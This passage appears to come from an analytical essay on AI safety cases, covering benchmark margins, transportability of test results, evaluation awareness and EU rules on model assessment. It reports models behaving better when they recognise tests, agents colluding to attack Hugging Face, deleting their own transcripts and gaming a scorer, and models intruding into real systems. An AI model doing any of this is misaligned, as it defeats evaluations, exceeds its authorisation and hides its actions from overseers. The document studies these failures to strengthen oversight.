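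A range can also be harder than the attack it stands in for. The earlier Mythos Preview got stuck in the office network of AISI's industrial-control test, at a point that an attacker with access to the control systems could have skipped. Evaluators can reduce this problem by starting some attempts partway through the range, so they can measure the model's ability at later steps even if it fails at an earlier one.

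Once a model completes a range, the developer can no longer use that range to argue that the model can't carry out the attack. The developer might argue instead that defenders would stop a real attack, but then the safety case depends on the defences, and the developer has to test the model against them.

### Whether benchmarks overstate real ability

METR left out proxy error, arguing that benchmarks overstate real-world ability. The evidence supports this for software in large, carefully maintained projects, for original research, and for laboratory work by novices using mid-2025 models. The evidence is weaker for cyberattacks, where whether benchmarks overstate ability depends on the target and on how much the attacker already knows.

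All these comparisons also involve ordinary users or agents working towards a legitimate standard of quality. Part of the gap in these comparisons comes from incomplete elicitation, which an attacker might correct, or from quality standards that an attacker can ignore. The gap may change over time too. METR's trials suggest that it did for developers, although the follow-up is too unreliable to show by how much. METR's comparison of code patches suggested that maintainers' approval rates were improving more slowly than test scores, which would widen the gap. However, the difference was not statistically significant when METR included only the best models of their time.

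The gap also varies between kinds of work. METR found that time horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, while those for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter. A software benchmark would therefore greatly overstate a model's ability to operate a computer by looking at the screen. But evaluators who use a visual task as a proxy for an attack that only requires writing commands could understate the danger by the same factor.

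For these reasons, a developer can't treat an average gap as a guaranteed one. Suppose real ability is typically half of what a benchmark suggests, but the ratio varies from case to case with a standard deviation of one doubling. If the variation is normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, real ability exceeds the benchmark result in about 16% of cases. To cover 95% of cases, the developer would have to multiply the benchmark result by about 1.6, even though the benchmark overstates ability on average. If the standard deviation were half a doubling, real ability would exceed the result in about 2% of cases, and the developer could cover 95% of cases without adjusting the result.

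A factor of 1.6 would raise the worst case in METR's projection for OpenAI from 13h25m to about 21 hours, just over METR's outer limit of 20 hours. METR's premise was still reasonable there because the measured horizon was far below the limit. METR also used the premise only to leave out an allowance, not to claim extra margin. Leaving out the allowance would be much harder to defend for Claude Opus 4.6, whose measured horizon was much closer to the same limit.

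A developer could justify having no allowance by comparing test results with real outcomes many times in the domain that matters. It would need 59 independent comparisons, all showing real ability no higher than the test result, to claim with 95% confidence that this holds at least 95% of the time. This is the same rule that gives the 59 reactor runs. METR's check of rejected patches covered 27 problems and found one exception.

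## Applying a result to different deployment conditions

Evaluators test a model in one configuration, with a particular version, set of tools, time limit and level of protection, but customers use it in others. A relation between test scores and real outcomes may not hold in those other configurations, and the reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case found only weak support for assuming that it did. A developer who wants to apply a result elsewhere has to list the differences and work out whether each one makes the result understate or overstate the danger in deployment.

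| Condition | Common difference in deployment | The test result is usually |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and permissions | The model has more tools and can change real files and accounts | Too optimistic |
| Memory | It keeps notes and history from earlier sessions | Too optimistic |
| Length of operation | It runs for days or weeks instead of hours | Too optimistic |
| Users | Most users are less skilled than the evaluators, but a few attackers are more skilled or more patient | Too pessimistic for most users, too optimistic for those attackers |
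| Interacting copies | Many copies run at once and can share what they find | Too optimistic |
| Network access | It can reach the internet | Too optimistic, unless real defenders make the task harder |
| Safeguards | Filters and monitors that were off in the test are on | Too pessimistic, if the safeguards work |

Permissions affect both how often a failure happens and how much harm it does. If a model suggests a wrong command in a chat, a person decides whether to run it, but a model that can run commands may delete files itself. Memory can also change what a model is able to do, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games.

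Longer operation gives a rare failure more chances to occur. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of taking a harmful action in any hour, the chance of at least one harmful action is 0.8% in an eight-hour test and 51% in 30 days of continuous operation. The hourly chance may also rise as the work goes on. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests may miss how a model's behavior changes as a conversation develops.

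The number of copies of an agent matters most when they can communicate. Suppose one agent has a 1% chance of finding the step that solves a task. At least one of 300 agents will find it about 95% of the time, and if that agent shares it, all 300 will have it. A low success rate for a single agent is therefore weak evidence that a large group would fail.

Tests without a product's safeguards should instead overstate its risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes tests of the model as an agent without the additional safeguards it has in production. The tested version can also be more capable than the released one. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, points out that METR had tested an early version of the model that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. But METR's estimate that AI speeds up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times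 concerned a different model, which the company uses internally and which tests of the released model don't cover.

A developer can safely leave a difference between test and deployment conditions uncorrected if it makes the result pessimistic. If the difference makes the result optimistic, the developer has to test the deployed configuration or add an allowance to its margin. It shouldn't assume that optimistic and pessimistic differences cancel out, because it rarely knows the size of either.

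### Reweighting by the deployment mix

One difference is easy to correct. If the test and the deployment contain the same types of task in different proportions, the developer can measure the failure rate on each type and average the rates using the deployment proportions:

deployment failure rate = sum over task types of (share of deployment × failure rate on that type).

Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of routine tasks and 2% of agentic tasks, in which it uses tools over many steps. In a test with 90% routine and 10% agentic tasks, the overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%. If customers use the model for 40% routine and 60% agentic tasks, the rate is 0.4 × 0.1% + 0.6 × 2% = 1.24%. A developer who applied the test average to this deployment would expect fewer than a quarter of the failures that occur, even though the measured rate for each type of task was correct.

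Reweighting also magnifies the uncertainty about any task type that was rare in the test. If only 1,000 of 10,000 test tasks were agentic, 20 failures among them are compatible with a true failure rate from 1.2% to 3.1%. The estimate for deployment then ranges from about 0.8% to 1.9%. With 6,000 agentic tasks and the same measured rate, the interval for agentic tasks would narrow to 1.7% to 2.4%, and the estimate for deployment to about 1.0% to 1.5%. Evaluators should therefore choose the test mix with the deployment in mind.

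The formula can't estimate the failure rate on a task type that was absent from the test. Suppose 5% of deployment consists of managing customers' bank accounts, which the evaluators never tested, and the other 95% has a failure rate of 1.24%. The failure rate on the new type could be anything from zero to 100%, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 1.2% to 6.2%. More tests of the old types won't narrow this range. The developer has to test the new type, forbid it or assume that the system always fails at it.

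Reweighting also assumes that users don't choose tasks because the model fails on them. Attackers do choose tasks this way, so for misuse the developer needs the rate on the model's weakest task type instead of an average across types.

### Transportability

Statisticians and medical researchers face the same problem when they apply a trial to a different population. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine applying the results of a randomised trial in Los Angeles to New York, where people are older on average. The natural method is to weight the effect in each Los Angeles age group by the share of New Yorkers of that age. This is the same calculation as the reweighting above, and it is correct only if people of a given age respond to the treatment the same way in both cities.

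Pearl and Bareinboim call a result transportable if researchers can calculate what would happen in a new setting from the original experiment and observations of the new setting, without running another experiment. Anything that works differently in the new setting must therefore be something researchers can learn through observation alone.

To check these conditions, researchers draw a diagram of causes and effects and mark every mechanism that might differ between the two settings. Leaving a mechanism unmarked explicitly assumes that it has not changed. If they have to mark every mechanism, they can't learn anything about the new setting from the experiment. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for applying a result to a new setting, and a procedure that finds the correct formula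 for doing so whenever one exists. But the procedure requires the diagram, which researchers have to draw from their knowledge of the subject.

The data alone can't show whether a result needs adjusting for a new population. In a second version of the example, the researchers applying the Los Angeles result to New York have no record of age, but they know how well people speak the language, which is related to age. The same language figures can arise because New Yorkers are older or because they learn the language younger. If New Yorkers are older, the researchers should adjust the result. If New Yorkers only learn the language younger and the two cities have the same age distribution, the researchers should use the result without adjustment.

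An AI developer can make this mistake by sorting tasks by the wrong feature. Suppose it sorts conversations by length instead of task type. In the test, 10% of long conversations are agentic, and long conversations fail 0.29% of the time. In deployment, 60% of long conversations are agentic, which raises their overall failure rate to 1.24%. Reweighting by length would still apply the 0.29% rate to long conversations in deployment, however accurately the developer measured their lengths, because length is only a proxy for the cause of the failures.

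The first condition covers a changed mix of tasks, since a developer can observe what its customers do. New permissions usually violate the second condition. A model that fails on 2% of agentic tasks when it can only read files may fail at a different rate when it can also delete them, and the developer can only find that rate by running another test. The mix of tasks can also depend on the model, because customers may give a better model harder work. A developer who reweights by the tasks customers gave its last model assumes that they will give the new one the same tasks.

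Pearl and Bareinboim remark that researchers tend to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", since a list of threats looks cautious while an explicit assumption invites criticism. Similarly, safety documents often warn that test conditions may differ from deployment, then apply the result anyway without stating which mechanisms are assumed to be the same in both.

### When the model recognises the test

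Being tested is one way that evaluation conditions differ from deployment. Reweighting the results can't correct for this, just as it can't correct for a missing task type, because a test contains no examples of real use. The difference doesn't matter if the model can't detect it or doesn't act on it.

Models are increasingly able to tell when they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. In 2026, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Anthropic also wrote that Claude Mythos 5 did not always put this awareness into words.

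cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, takes the latest figures from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of an automated audit, and a judge scored each one. In 43% of them, the investigator's readings linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These percentages measure something different from the 20.6% in the OpenAI run, so they don't show how fast awareness has grown since then. But the rise among Anthropic's own models used one method.

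Other developers also report more evaluation awareness in newer models. thezvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Argon shows much more of it than earlier Gemini models, and thezvi finds evidence in *Gemini 4 Argon* both for and against an effect on the model's results.

Cheema objects that the Mythos 5.2 card gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect of awareness on behaviour. A reader who knows only that awareness shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts can't tell whether to adjust Anthropic's conclusions up or down.

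### Which way awareness changes results

The strongest evidence comes from experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested but keep the task the same. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes one by OpenAI and Apollo Research. After the researchers trained models not to scheme, covert behaviour became less common in tests. Suppressing the models' reasoning about being tested made it more common again, and inserting such reasoning made it less common. At least part of the improvement therefore came from the models recognising the test.

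peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports a simpler experiment with a honeypot, a test environment that tempts a model to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. With one extra line in the prompt, which said that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. An evaluator whose test was that obvious would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating almost fivefold. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took only a few days and the comparison covers one environment.

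Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of whether six models respect warnings, both in a test and in similar situations from real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being evaluated in 57% to 84% of the test runs, compared with 5% to 24% of the real cases. Their success depended on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they correctly guessed that they should respect warnings, but in only 22.8% of runs where they guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, which would be a reason to ignore the warnings. The match between test and real cases was approximate, so awareness may not explain the whole gap.

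Results from simulated robots are even less consistent. In *SayDo* (2026), 24% of the runs in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash suspected a test were unsafe, compared with 39% of other runs. Yet in one run the model reasoned that refusing might be the right answer in a simulated evaluation, decided that the evaluators probably wanted the task done, and carried it out. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites earlier work in which the effect varied between models in size and direction. A study by Knecht and colleagues, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that stated awareness had little effect on behaviour.

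A developer therefore can't apply a standard correction and has to measure the effect for its own model and test. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this effect the "evaluation differential" and define it as the rate of a behaviour under test-like conditions minus the rate on the same tasks under deployment-like conditions. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and a developer wants to claim a rate below 10% in deployment. If being in a test lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the deployment rate is 25% and the claim is false.

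Applying a result to different deployment conditions also requires working out which claims still hold. A claim that a model can do something remains true however the evaluators obtained the result, but an estimate of how often it does so becomes less reliable. The claims most likely to turn out to be false are that a behaviour stays below some limit, when the model could suppress that behaviour during a test. These include inability arguments about abilities the model might hide.

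Evaluators could discard the runs in which the model recognised the test if they could reliably identify them and enough runs remained. If the model recognised the test in 43% of 300 clean runs, 171 would remain, and the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 1.8% instead of 1%. If it recognised the test in 99%, only three would remain, too few for a useful bound. But evaluators can't reliably identify these runs. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that an Anthropic method for reading internal activity found signs of recognition in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified and 16% of tests of destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations, and that models said they recognised a test substantially less often. The most dangerous-looking tasks also probably arouse suspicion most often, so discarding those runs would leave the milder ones.

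Evaluators can use a tool from *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) to measure how easily models recognise individual benchmarks, including those in developers' current system cards. If models recognise the tests very easily, the honest course may be to withhold a conclusion. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that one outside evaluator refused to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the tests.

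### Tests built from real usage

Another approach is to make the test nearly indistinguishable from deployment. OpenAI's simulation, in which a new model continues old ChatGPT conversations, comes close for chat. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each kind of traditional evaluation as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The model explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs on traditional alignment evaluations, and in 0.018% of real conversations. In the simulated conversations, every measure of test awareness was within a factor of 2.6 of its value in real conversations.

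When the real frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the simulation also predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds of disallowed content that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covers, predictions from the simulation were right 92% of the time, while predictions from the difficult prompts were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

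Predicting the actual rates was harder. Forecasts generally fell within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model, although the simulation's forecasts were closer in 11 of 20 categories. Many rates had hardly changed, which favours that assumption. But the assumption can never predict an increase, and the simulation was better in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially.

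Williams and colleagues then separated errors caused by a changed mix of conversations from errors caused by an unrealistic simulation. They had GPT-5.4 continue both its own real conversations and those of the earlier model. With a perfect simulation, the changed mix would have caused at most about a 2.5-fold error, far below the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. In Pearl and Bareinboim's terms, what people asked for had changed less than how the model's surroundings worked, and reweighting can correct only for changes in what people ask for.

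Tools are the hardest part to simulate, since an unreleased model can't safely act on live systems. For coding work inside OpenAI, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. A model that tried to pick out the real transcript chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had only the conversation, and 49.5% of the time when it also had a copy of the code, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Guessing would give 50%. But according to Infobae, OpenAI warns that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

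Outside evaluators have no access to private conversations. Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The method is still accurate enough for a rough check on a developer's claims about chat.

These forecasts, like any failure rate among ordinary users, don't support a claim of inability. The evidence also covers only part of OpenAI's traffic, because the main study excluded business accounts, API use and conversations with attached files. A developer could credit the evidence for ordinary chat but would need other tests for other uses.

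### Failed assumptions in the 2026 incidents

Evaluators can also be wrong about the conditions of the test itself. In July 2026, OpenAI ran many agents on a cybersecurity benchmark without enabling internet access or communication between agents. The evaluators could reasonably assume that each agent was working alone in a closed environment.

Both assumptions were false. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. According to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, about 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also found ways to alter or delete their own transcripts, so the evaluators could no longer assume the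 transcripts were complete.

The failure of isolation affects the scores as well as security. Agents that share their findings aren't independent trials. With a correlation of only 0.1 between their results, 1,200 runs would provide about as much information as ten independent ones. The agents were also working together to fool the automated scorer, so their results did not measure what one agent could do honestly. A safety case based on single-agent tests would not have covered 700 agents acting together, even if every test had been accurate.

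The incident also showed how hard it can be to find out afterwards what the test conditions were. METR's three investigators had six days at OpenAI and, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to search the records. They saw no sign that it had lied, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The failed assumption was that the tests had no internet access. The prompts told the models this, but a connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which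 provided the test environment. Neither company had checked carefully enough to notice.

The models accepted what the prompt said and took most of what they found to be part of the exercise. They mistook reality for a test and behaved worse, whereas the usual worry about evaluation awareness is that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in reality. The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a real system and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

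These runs don't give a failure rate for deployment, because the prompt misinformed the models and the usual safeguards were off. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. But a developer can't assume that confusing a real system with a simulated one is only a problem in tests, because a customer creates the same situation by telling an agent that it is working on a copy of a database when it is connected to the original.

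In both cases the evaluators had written down or configured a condition but had not confirmed that it held during the tests. A safety case that relies on isolation should include evidence for it, such as attempts to reach the internet from inside the environment before the tests and records of network activity during them.

### What a creditable claim must state

Published results seldom describe the test configuration in enough detail to show whether a deployment differs from it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) surveyed about 102,000 reported results and found that 96.5% of the distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them, such as the prompt template or token limit. Developers omitted such details more often than outside evaluators did.

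Makers of self-driving cars specify an operational design domain, meaning the places, roads and weather in which a system is supposed to work. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that this domain is part of any safety claim and can't be added afterwards as a qualification. A good record over millions of miles in one set of cities supports a claim about similar driving, but claims about other conditions need their own evidence. They also warn against counting failures without accounting for how much a system is used, because a widely used system will have more incidents even if it is safer.

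A claim about an AI model can follow the same pattern. It should state the configuration that evaluators tested, the range of use for which the developer wants credit, and the monitoring that will show when use leaves that range. Suppose the developer in the reweighting example can accept a failure rate of 1.5%. With 1,000 agentic tests, the failure rate on agentic tasks could be as high as 3.1%, so it could allow agentic tasks to make up only about 46% of use. With 6,000 tests the upper limit falls to 2.4%, and the permitted share rises to about 60%, leaving aside the much smaller uncertainty about routine tasks. The whole claim might then look like this:

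| Condition | Tested | Permitted | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task mix | 4,000 routine and 6,000 agentic tasks | Agentic tasks up to 60% of use | Weekly share of each task type |
| Tools | File access and a command line | The same tools, without access to payments or accounts | Record of every permission a customer grants |
| Length and memory | Sessions of up to eight hours, with no memory between them | The same | Automatic stop after eight hours |
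| Copies | One agent at a time | One agent per task, with no shared storage | Alert on any contact between agents |
| Network | Ten listed websites | The same ten | Alert on any other connection |
| Safeguards | Off | On | Regular attempts to get past them |

Only the safeguards differ between the second and third columns, and that difference makes the test too pessimistic. If the developer wanted to permit shared storage or longer sessions, it would have to test them first. The table leaves out evaluation awareness, which the developer can't control by restricting its customers. The developer would have to report separately how often the model recognised the tests and how the failure rate changed when evaluators removed the cues that it was being tested.

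In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) propose a similar document for AI systems that judge people, such as job applicants. They also propose that the institution state in advance what it will do if the evidence no longer supports the claim, such as narrowing the permitted use or withdrawing the claim. For a capability claim, this includes deciding when the developer has to test again.

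The monitoring has to work even if the model doesn't cooperate. The OpenAI agents altered their own transcripts, so a developer should keep its records where agents can't write to them. The monitoring also has to detect incidents quickly. The first of Anthropic's incidents took place in April, and the company found it on 24 July, after another developer's disclosure prompted it to look. The two affected organisations it had reached by the time of its report had not noticed anything.

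## Rules for claiming margin, and when credit expires

Until recently, developers decided for themselves how wide a margin had to be and which changes would invalidate a claim. The EU now has rules on both for the most capable models. The largest developers also have their own policies, which differ from the EU's rules and from one another.

### The margin in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks or humans losing control of a model. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) describes one way to comply.

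Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, a provider divides each risk into tiers, which work as capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The provider then decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for:

- changes in the risk itself, such as capability gains after the assessment;
- errors in the assessment, such as weak elicitation, taking into account how accurate similar assessments have been in the past;
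- safeguards that fail because someone circumvents, deactivates or subverts them.

The first two items cover the growth and elicitation allowances in the margin calculation. The calculation has no allowance for the third because a pure inability argument doesn't rely on safeguards. A provider can take past accuracy into account only if it records its predictions and later compares them with results.

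Measure 7.2 requires the provider to submit a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The report must justify why the risks are acceptable, give details of the margin, and state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. In the intrusion example, the developer might write that its argument fails if better tools more than triple the length of the tasks the model can complete, or if customers connect the model to password stores. Reviewers could then hold the developer to these conditions.

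The Code doesn't set a minimum margin or an acceptable probability of harm, and providers may express their estimates in words, such as "moderate", instead of numbers. Two providers with identical evidence could therefore choose margins of a factor of two and a factor of ten, and each could call its choice appropriate. By contrast, the NRC's rules for reactors set a temperature limit, and its guidance set a 95% probability of staying below it. Nobody in 2025 could have justified one figure for risks as different as bioweapons and manipulation, so there was a good reason not to copy this approach. But without a figure, the AI Office has to make its own technical argument to reject a margin as too small.

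The Code is also voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a provider that signs the Code can follow it to demonstrate compliance with the Act. The Commission lists 28 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Providers that don't sign must still obey the Act and demonstrate their compliance another way.

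The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the Commission's powers. The Commission could therefore test a model itself to check the provider's margin. But unlike the NRC with reactors, it doesn't have to approve a model before release. A provider only has to submit its Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office agrees and has an interim report.

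### When a justification lapses

Under Measure 7.6, a provider must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. The Code's examples include:

- one of the conditions the provider named in advance has occurred;
- further training, new tools or more computing power during use have materially changed what the model can do;
- customers are using the model in materially different ways;
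- the model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or near miss;
- new findings show that the tests don't reflect the real world, or evaluators have developed much better tests.

The last ground matters because a model can become more dangerous even if its provider does nothing. If a provider had relied on GPT-4 Turbo's first score on software exploits, it would have had reason to reopen its report when Project Naptime's scaffolding was published. A "similar" model may also belong to another company. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found three intrusions, so the rule could well catch problems a provider would otherwise miss.

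When a provider changes a model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. In other cases it has a "reasonable" time. Providers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of how the company meets its legal duties, describes this rule more loosely:

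| | Code of Practice | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Every six months | Send the AI Office an updated report | Determine whether to update the report |
| Exception for an unchanged model | Its capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed | Its capabilities have not materially changed |
| Exception for a coming release | The provider will release a more capable model in less than a month | OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month |

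The second row matters most because a model that became more inclined to deceive people, or gained access to customers' email, would no longer fall under the Code's exception but could still fall under OpenAI's if its capabilities stayed the same. However, OpenAI lists riskier use and serious incidents as separate grounds for an update, and as a signatory it is still bound by the Code's wording.

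### The standard for evaluations

Appendix 3 requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity. Internal validity means results are accurate within the test. A provider can support this with large enough samples, repeated runs and careful reading of transcripts. External validity means results are a good guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. A provider may show this by documenting how varied the test environment is and how it differs from the real world.

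Documentation alone is weak evidence of external validity, because a provider can describe a difference accurately without knowing whether it matters. The provider should also say which differences could change the result and what it has done to find out.

The requirements for elicitation are stronger. Evaluators must match both the abilities of the attackers in the provider's risk scenarios and the tools that customers are likely to use. They must also minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, about twice as long as METR had for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

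However, Appendix 3 doesn't say how capable an attacker evaluators should assume. The Code's security rules are more specific, and compare outsiders who might try to steal a model to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Providers could use the same description for misuse. Evaluators would then have to show that their elicitation was as good as such a team could manage, which is a much clearer standard than "state of the art".

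Qualified outside evaluators must normally test the model too. If a provider searches early and can't find a qualified evaluator, it may go ahead without one, but it must take the extra uncertainty into account. A missing outside evaluation should therefore widen the margin, although the Code again doesn't specify by how much.

### Relying on an earlier model

Appendix 2 exempts a provider from some of this work if a new model is no riskier than one it already understands. The earlier model is the "safe reference model", and the new one is a "similarly safe or safer model". If the new model qualifies on a particular risk, the provider doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies on every risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly updates.

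A reference model must meet three criteria:

- it was on the market before the Code came out, or it has been through the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its report;
- the provider knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards;
- there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

To rely on it, the provider must show that:

- it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm;
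- the new model scores no higher on any relevant light-weight benchmark, apart from negligible error and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk;
- no known difference between the models could materially increase the risk.

The provider must justify all this in its Model Report and include a "sufficiently wide" margin for measurement error and missing information.

The exemption makes sense for a small, cheap version of an existing model that scores lower on every test, because evaluators have limited time and should spend it on models that might be dangerous. But the first criterion for a reference model is too generous, because a model released before July 2025 can qualify without going through the Code's full assessment. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement in which the experts who led the drafting name OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4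 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models at the time. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had passed the company's threshold for stronger safeguards. A new model that matched Opus 4's scores would therefore be riskier than Opus 4 if its safeguards were weaker.

The benchmark criterion also fails once models score near the maximum on a benchmark. If the reference model and the new one both score 98%, the new model may still be much more capable on harder tasks.

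Small gains can also accumulate. Appendix 2 doesn't prevent a similarly safe model from becoming the reference for the next one, provided it has been through the full assessment and the AI Office has its report. Suppose a model scores 50% on a benchmark of 500 questions and each successor scores three percentage points higher than the last. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 3.2 points, so no single gain can be distinguished from chance. But after five releases the score is 65%, nearly five standard errors above the original. Gains in time horizon can accumulate too: a horizon that grows by 10% with each release nearly doubles in seven releases. OpenAI cited the accumulation of small gains to explain its caution about ChatGPT agent.

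A provider could solve this problem by comparing each new model with the last one that outside evaluators tested, instead of with its immediate predecessor. Under the current text, the AI Office would have to argue that the accumulated gain gives "reasonable grounds" to doubt the latest model in the series. If a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

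### What the companies promise

Anthropic used to have a rule that prevented this kind of accumulation. METR's comparison of company policies quotes Anthropic's earlier approach, which paired each capability threshold with required safeguards. Version 2 of the policy called for a new comprehensive assessment when a model's gains since the last one matched a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms). It also called for one after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. If each release had used 1.3 times the effective compute of the one before, the sixth release after an assessment would have triggered a new one.

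A trigger based on training computation doesn't account for the computation users spend running the model. On AISI's cyber tasks, a larger token budget alone raised the estimated time horizon sevenfold. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in February 2026, relies mainly on published risk reports instead, so the quality of the argument in each report matters more. METR found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

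Google DeepMind has also moved away from fixed intervals. In the first version of its framework, it aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. In version 2.0, it said only that it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly". Version 3.1, from April 2026, requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. A later version of that model needs another full assessment only if it is materially more capable and the company believes the gain could undermine the case for accepting the risk.

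Google DeepMind builds in margin by setting alert thresholds low enough to give warning before a model could reach a dangerous level between assessments. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or adjust the thresholds. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company investigates further and may move the threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the dangerous level. Moving it is reasonable if new evidence supports that judgement, as harder tests partly did for Gemini 3 Pro. Without such evidence, the company would be claiming extra margin only because the model had reached the threshold.

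A bigger weakness is that Google DeepMind requires a safety case when a model has reached a critical capability level, but not when the company concludes that it hasn't. The company deems the risk acceptable below that level, and below the lower levels it tracks for some risks, because the model shouldn't have the necessary capabilities. This is an inability argument, but the company doesn't have to set it out in full. A developer therefore has to write more when it accepts the conservative bound than when it asks for credit. It would be better to require a safety case in both situations, especially when a model has passed an alert threshold.

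The company treats AI research differently. It may use its own rate of progress as evidence because it doesn't expect other groups to put significantly more effort than it does into speeding up AI research. That largely avoids the problem of a more skilled outside user. But a model reaches the first of the two research thresholds only after people have used it to accelerate AI progress substantially. The company's rate of progress can confirm this acceleration after it happens, but evaluators need earlier measures, such as the share of research work that still depends on people, to warn them beforehand.

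OpenAI gives no fixed distance from a threshold either. Its main example of a safety margin is treating a model as over the threshold when OpenAI can't rule this out. It also says that some tests can help rule out dangerous capability, while treating any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on capability. Both can be true only if the tests are so easy that failing them shows the model lacks something the harm requires, or if the score is so low that better elicitation couldn't make up the difference. OpenAI would have to explain which applies to each test.

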